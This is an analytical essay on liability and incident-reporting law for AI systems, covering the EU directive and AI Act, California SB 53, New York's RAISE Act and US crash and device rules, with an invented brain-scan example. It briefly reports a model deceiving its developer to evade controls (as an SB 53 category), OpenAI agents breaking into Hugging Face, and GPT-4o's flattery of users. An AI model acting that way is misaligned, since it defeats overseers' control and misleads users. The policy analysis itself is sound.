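An invented case shows how the rules might work. In 2027 a company starts selling a program that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves urgent ones to the top of the doctor's list. A man falls off a ladder and goes to hospital. The program rates his scan as not urgent, so a doctor reads it five hours later and finds a large bleed. The man loses the use of his left arm. Nobody can say why the program rated the scan as not urgent.

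The directive covers his claim because the program is a product, the company sold it after the directive's starting date, and he suffered a personal injury. His lawyer presents the scan, the low score and a specialist's opinion that the bleed was easy to see. The judge finds the claim plausible and orders the company to hand over its test results, its update history and complaints from other hospitals. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect.

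One missed bleed does not prove a defect, since the company had stated that the program misses 2% of them. But according to the records, since an update in March it has missed 9 of 60 bleeds on scans from the make of scanner that the hospital uses. If the true miss rate were still 2%, the probability of nine or more misses would be about three in a million. Even if the lawyer checked a dozen makes to find this one, chance is a poor explanation. She can argue that a defect is likely, and that proving it fully would require explaining the model's weights.

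She also has to connect the defect with the injury. If the miss rate rose from 2% to 15% and the update did not prevent any other misses, then 13 of every 15 misses are due to the update, and the probability that this miss was one of them is about 87%. Suppose prompt surgery saves the use of the arm in 60% of such patients. Each step is likely, but the probability of both is only 0.87 × 0.6, or 52%. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, and national courts may not multiply the probabilities. The man may not need this calculation, because the court must presume the causal link if it accepts that the program was defective and that late treatment is a typical result of such a defect.

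The company can now try to rebut the presumption by running his scan through the version from before March. If that version also gives the scan a low score, the update probably made no difference to him. If it rates the scan as urgent, the result strengthens his case. Only the company can easily run this test, and the presumption gives it a reason to do so.

The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive allows this defence, although member states may exclude it in some circumstances. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what this company knew. Sorting the results by make of scanner would have revealed the misses, so the defence should fail even though the internal cause is still unknown. The company also cannot avoid liability by saying that the fault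 appeared after the sale, because it controlled the update.

Finally, the company might blame the hospital for taking five hours to read the scan. Under the directive, the manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a third party helped cause the damage, though the victim's own negligence can reduce it. In the Key Largo case, if the $43 million was Tesla's 33% share, the whole loss was about $130 million, and a European court that found Autopilot defective could have made Tesla pay all of it under this rule. But the directive covers only compensation, not the punitive damages that made up most of the American award.

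If the program had been an insulin pump that delivered ten times the right dose, the obvious malfunction would have been enough for a court to presume a defect. But if the records had shown a steady miss rate of 2% on every make of scanner, the man would have had a much weaker claim, because the program would have been as safe as the company had promised, and perhaps safer than a tired doctor. He could have received nothing from the manufacturer, even though he had lost the use of his arm through an unexplained error.

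### Harm that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own, so it would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes its purpose as setting common rules on the disclosure of information and the burden of proof in such claims. The directive could have helped someone who lost a job offer because of a biased hiring program. In its work programme for 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. People with these claims still depend on national rules, under which they may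 have to prove fault without access to the developer's records.

### Who should bear the cost?

Suppose a medical program injures ten patients a year, each loses €500,000, and four of them can prove the company was careless. If the company pays only for proven fault, it pays €2 million and the other six patients bear the remaining €3 million. If it must pay unless it proves it was careful, and it can't prove this in any of the ten cases, it pays the full €5 million. A fund could instead collect the €5 million from everyone who benefits, which for 100,000 patients a year is €50 each plus the cost of running the fund.

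| Rule | Who bears the cost of an unexplained failure | A typical industry argument | A typical claimant argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The victim, unless she can prove carelessness | Careful companies should not pay for errors they could not foresee | The company holds the evidence of its own carelessness |
| Strict liability for defects | The manufacturer if the victim can show a defect, otherwise the victim | Fear of large awards keeps useful products off the market | The manufacturer earns the profit and can make the product safer |
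| Reversed burden of proof | The company, unless it can disprove fault or causation | Proving that a learned model did not cause harm may be impossible | Only the company can run the necessary tests |
| Insurance or a no-fault fund | Everyone who pays premiums or contributions | Careful companies may end up paying for careless ones | Payment is quick, but it may be low and nobody has to explain the failure |

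The European directive combines strict liability with limited help for claimants in proving their case. One of its stated aims is to avoid fully reversing the burden of proof, so claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

In the Benavides appeal, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Each side could be right about different products. Some evidence may eventually come from Europe, where the Commission must evaluate the directive's costs and benefits by December 2030 and report on whether companies can get insurance.

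Liability rules also affect how many failures are explained. Under a fault rule, a company that investigates thoroughly may uncover its own carelessness, while one that never looks may be safer in court. Presumptions against companies that cannot account for a failure reduce that advantage, but the fear of lawsuits could also discourage frank postmortems. For example, OpenAI's admission that it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts would help a claimant's lawyer. The directive addresses a small part of this problem by providing that a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

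Tesla told Judge Bloom that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). But someone has to bear those harms, and insurance spreads them most easily when accidents are independent. Crashes caused by one bad update to a whole fleet would be much harder to insure than the same number of unrelated crashes.

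A no-fault fund would most help the man whose scan was among the ordinary 2%. The directive lets member states compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt, preferably without public money. Some countries already compensate people harmed by medicines even when the drugs were not defective, and they could do the same for medical software.

If a fund compensated people without investigating why a product failed, the public might never learn the cause. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had passed up "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened. If they had accepted a confidential settlement, the jury would never have seen the video from the snapshot.

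## What must be recorded, reported and investigated after deployment?

Lawsuits uncover evidence about the few failures that end up in court, and only if the parties don't settle first. Reporting rules can reveal many more, because they require a company to tell a government about a failure even if no victim sues. How much anyone learns from the reports depends on which events the rules cover and whether companies must report a cause.

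### What counts as an incident

Waymo's taxis hit nobody when they drove past stopped school buses in 2025, so not everyone would call those events incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions of an incident, including those of the AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The table adds the OECD's definition of a hazard, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and definitions from two laws, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian text.

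| Definition | What it covers | Does passing a school bus without hurting anyone count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Yes |
| OECD, "incident" | Events in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No, but it is a "hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident |
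| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of event involving the largest general-purpose models | No |

Three of California's four reportable events require actual harm. One is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, and another is a loss of control with the same result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The fourth is the only one that can be a near miss, so developers don't have to report more ordinary near misses. It occurs when a model deceives its developer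 to get around the developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Near misses can reveal as much about a fault as injuries do, because luck often decides which occurs. Take the invented program that missed 9 of 60 bleeds on brain scans from one make of scanner. Suppose ten hospitals each supplied six of the 60 scans, and doctors caught every miss in time. No hospital would have an injury to report. Even at the normal miss rate of 2%, about one hospital in nine would see at least one miss in six scans, so a single miss wouldn't alarm anyone. Only someone who received reports from all ten hospitals would see the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

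The definitions also don't specify what counts as one incident. NHTSA counted each case of unexpected braking in Teslas separately, but a database editor might enter them all as one fault. The flattering version of GPT-4o could likewise count as one incident or as one per user harmed. Until databases have a consistent rule, a rise in their totals may reflect a change in counting rather than more failures.

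### Europe's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that serve as safety parts of machines. The Act also covers companies based outside Europe if they sell in Europe, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and developers and operators must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also have a plan for monitoring their products after sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans.

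The European Commission's *Article 73* requires developers to report serious incidents to national authorities. A developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline for reporting depends on the harm.

| Event | Latest report after the company learns of it |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
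| "Widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete, but the developer must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule should protect evidence, but it does not clearly cover emergency repairs, such as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. A developer can preserve the evidence during a quick repair by saving a copy of the faulty version and its settings.

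The Act's definition of a serious incident covers only events that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm, which is hard to establish when a failure is unexplained. Suppose a program that ranks emergency calls puts a man with chest pain low in the queue, and he suffers lasting heart damage. If nobody can say whether a faster ambulance would have helped, the developer might argue that it doesn't yet know of a serious incident and that the 15-day reporting period hasn't begun. This argument is harder to make for deaths, which the developer must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. Applying the same rule to serious injuries would remove the advantage of investigating slowly.

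The Act requires companies to report a cause but doesn't specify how deep the explanation must go. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft form includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. A company could answer both questions by describing little more than the sequence of events. The Commission opened its draft guidance and form for comment in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)), but had not published the final guidance by the following summer.

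The AI Act requires less reporting from some industries because other laws already require reports from them. Under the Act, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries under Europe's medical-device rules. A&O Shearman, a law firm, describes a similar division for financial companies, which would report cases such as discriminatory loan decisions under the AI Act.

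Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the form follows the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. A draft of that code called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", which the high-risk form does not. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* pointed out that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

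### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their developers' duties, including the duty to keep logs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates. The rules now apply to uses such as hiring and policing from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to safety parts of regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

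The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter and seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. It covers only high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so the duty probably has little effect before December 2027. The separate duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

Several countries were also not ready to receive reports. By the summer of 2026, only a few member states, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact for the Act.

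### California and New York

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Its reporting rules cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

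The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It need not give a cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The law leaves out many serious events. For example, if nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the rule on loss of control would not apply. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it caused catastrophic harm or if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the law also does not cover disinformation, discrimination or environmental damage. Every developer of a frontier model has to report incidents. CalMatters says the law targets only companies with annual revenue of $500 million, but that limit applies to other duties,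 such as publishing a safety framework.

The public will see little of what companies report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If only one or two events a year meet the definition, the office will find it hard to describe them without identifying the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

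New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version defined incidents by the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California, but as in California, the report needs only a short description. The shorter deadline helps in an emergency but gives engineers less time to find a cause.

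### American rules for cars and medical devices

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless software. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or set off an airbag. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed, and they must report a driverless car's minor crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

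On the crash form, companies report part of what happened, including the car's speed, the weather and a short narrative, but they don't have to give a cause. They can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the software version confidential, as Tesla has done. NHTSA asks for a cause only if there is a later recall. Waymo gave one on its recall form after the school-bus violations.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more of medical device makers. They must report within 30 days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, a rule that covers many near misses. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The maker must investigate each event and evaluate its cause, but the regulation doesn't require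 it to explain a model's weights.

These rules work better for an obvious malfunction, such as an overdose from a pump, than for a learned model. The maker of the brain-scan program could regard any single missed bleed as normal performance. The malfunction is the rise in misses on one make of scanner, which no single doctor can see. The maker also depends on doctors to notice errors. If a doctor trusts the program and overlooks the same bleed, the miss may never be reported.

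### Three earlier failures under these rules

The table applies the rules in force to three failures from earlier years.

| Failure | Reportable? | To whom | Causal information required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watson's advice to give bevacizumab to a bleeding patient | Perhaps, if the software counts as a medical device and the fault reached customers | FDA | The maker's investigation and evaluation of the cause |
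| GPT-4o's flattery | Only if it led to serious harm, such as to a user's health | AI Office | Under the draft code, the chain of events and a root cause analysis |
| The fatal Tesla crash at Mountain View | Yes, within five days | NHTSA | None, only details such as speed and a short narrative |

IBM might not have had to report Watson's advice, because American law exempts some software that advises doctors if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. If the advice never left testing, as MSK believed, that would also have helped IBM, but not with the unsafe recommendations that customers had found.

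OpenAI would not have had to report that GPT-4o was too flattering. It might have had to report a user's mental-health crisis, but only if it had some reason to connect the crisis with the model. The *New York Times* did not tie the crises it reported to the April update. The flattery would fall far short of a critical safety incident under California's law.

The Mountain View crash is clearly reportable. The car had turned left near the same spot twice before, but those errors are not reportable because the driver corrected the steering each time. A rule covering repeated steering errors at one location could have warned Tesla and NHTSA before he died. Reporting would need to be automatic, since few drivers would file a report after correcting the steering.

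### What reports contain in practice

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely heavily on the news, so they mostly contain failures that journalists noticed and found interesting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds that reports to such databases are voluntary and usually leave out the sensitive records that investigators need to find a cause, such as an agent's written reasoning. The AI Incident Database offers several schemes for classifying causes and harms, but Sidhu and colleagues found that editors had not applied any of them to the whole collection. In one 2024 project they cite, language models inferred potential causes from incident reports, but such reports rarely contain enough detail to confirm them.

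Official forms could produce better evidence, but the drafts cover different information. The Commission asks for the product's identification and software version. The OECD asks whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether the failure was in the data, the model or the wider system. The OECD's questions are better for comparing causes, but a company can seldom answer them within days.

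Even simple questions on the Commission's form can be ambiguous. An incident's "end date", for example, could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose that companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that authorities give each incident a number that links the first report to later ones. Regulators could then check how often the cause given in a first report still stands after the investigation.

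A company can report only what it detects. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described a channel for outsiders to report problems. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, clearly described a way to trace a model's output or use in other companies' products. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. These figures measure public commitments, and companies may do more than they publish.

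### Investigators who do not work for the company

All these rules leave most of the investigation to the company whose system failed. Another model is the NTSB, which is separate from NHTSA and so can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It publishes detailed findings. The board lets companies take part and supply engineers, but it can exclude them, as it did Tesla. American law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports on causes as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts.

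Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors with a similar role. Their job is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of self-driving vehicles, not to assign blame. The government plans to have the full Act in force in the second half of 2027. The inspectors will deal with incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. A crash like the one at Mountain View, where the driver was supposed to supervise the car, would fall outside their remit unless an authorised vehicle was also involved.

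Some researchers want an equivalent body for AI in general. Europe's AI Office already has many of the powers such a body would need over certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendments, the office can enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. If a company refuses, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office can also order "access to, and explanations relating to" an AI system, though a company can only provide the explanations it has.

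But the AI Office is a regulator, so it opens a formal investigation when it suspects that a company has broken the law, whereas NTSB can investigate an accident in which everyone followed the rules. In the decisions it must publish, the AI Office names the company and gives any penalty, but it need not explain the failure. NTSB found at Tempe that the rules themselves were inadequate, and an office that enforces the rules may be slow to reach such a finding.

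A general AI investigator could lose evidence in a way the NTSB seldom does. Police can impound a wrecked car, but a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, and the developer may replace it within days. The investigator would need the power to order the developer to immediately save the model, its settings and its logs. It would also have to choose a few cases from a very large number. The most useful to investigate would be new kinds of failure, or failures in components that many products share, even if the first victims suffered little harm.

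### Objections to reporting and investigation

Developers worry that reports will expose trade secrets, or help attackers by describing weaknesses. Some of this concern is fair, but investigators can read confidential material without publishing it. The NTSB reported how Uber's software labelled the woman at Tempe from one moment to the next, without publishing the software's code. Secrecy rules can also hide facts of little use to a competitor, such as whether a car's software was steering when it crashed. California's rules on published safety documents offer a possible compromise. A developer may redact these documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The state could apply the same rule to incident reports.

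Privacy is a harder problem for chatbots than for cars, since a conversation that preceded a mental-health crisis may contain intimate details of the user's life. In the first report, a regulator usually needs only confirmation that the company has saved the conversation, so that an investigator can read it later under strict rules. But the company must then keep the conversation longer than it otherwise would, perhaps against the wishes of the user or their family.

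Reporting every near miss would also create a lot of work. If an official spent half an hour on each of the 25,900 braking incidents in Teslas, she would need about 13,000 hours, or more than seven working years. That is a weak argument against counting minor events, though it is a good one against requiring a detailed report of each. Companies could send regulators monthly totals by software version and type of failure, and regulators could ask for full reports on a random sample. These totals would have revealed the missed bleeds in the ten hospitals.

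Few people can investigate a large model, and many of them work for the companies that an agency would investigate. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, which helps if they are independent. For most of the failures whose causes developers have published, finding the cause took ordinary engineering skills, such as reading logs and comparing software versions. An agency could therefore do much of its work without specialists in neural networks, and bring them in when the evidence pointed to the model.

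Finally, companies fear that lawyers will use their reports against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the FDA's rules contain a similar provision, but lawyers can still read a damaging report. American aviation gives more protection to people who report near misses. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

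AI regulators could copy this protection for near misses, where there is usually no victim who needs the evidence. Extending it to the original records of an injury would be unfair. In the Key Largo case, the victims needed the car's data to show what it had detected. The rule for NTSB reports is a reasonable model because it protects the investigators' conclusions and leaves the facts available to both sides.

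### Ordering a recall without knowing the cause

A regulator can act before a failure has been explained. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a regulator can estimate both from crashes, complaints and tests. NHTSA based its case against Autopilot on crashes rather than on a cause inside the system. A rule that required regulators to find an internal cause before acting would favour the companies whose systems were hardest to understand.

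Under the AI Act, a recall can mean returning a system to its developer, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal stops companies from supplying the system to new customers. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report of a serious incident. It can order a recall if a product poses a serious risk that no other measure would remove. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over a dangerous model.

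A repair is harder to judge when nobody knows what caused the failure. If Tesla made cruise control turn off when a driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, an engineer could check the change on a test track in an afternoon. Without a known cause, she can only watch whether the failure comes back.

Checking whether a fix worked can take a long time. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis illegally passes one in every 200 stopped school buses it meets, and the company issues an update. Even if the update did nothing, there is a 37% chance that the next 200 encounters will pass without a violation (0.995²⁰⁰). By the rule of three, the company needs about 600 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below one in 200. It should count encounters rather than miles, because a taxi can drive many miles without meeting a stopped school bus.

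The regulator also has to check that the conditions have not changed. Waymo's months without a school-bus citation, for example, include the summer, when most American schools are closed. A citation requires someone to see the violation. A count of school-bus encounters from the taxis' own cameras, checked against the buses' cameras, would be much better evidence. Waymo could also run the software through recordings of the earlier violations and stage new encounters on a closed track.

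A company can also avoid the wait by going back to an earlier version, whose record the regulator already knows. This works only if the earlier version was acceptable, which the March version of GPT-4o was not. If no acceptable version exists, the regulator can restrict the system to conditions in which it has worked, and lift the restriction when the company has collected enough evidence.
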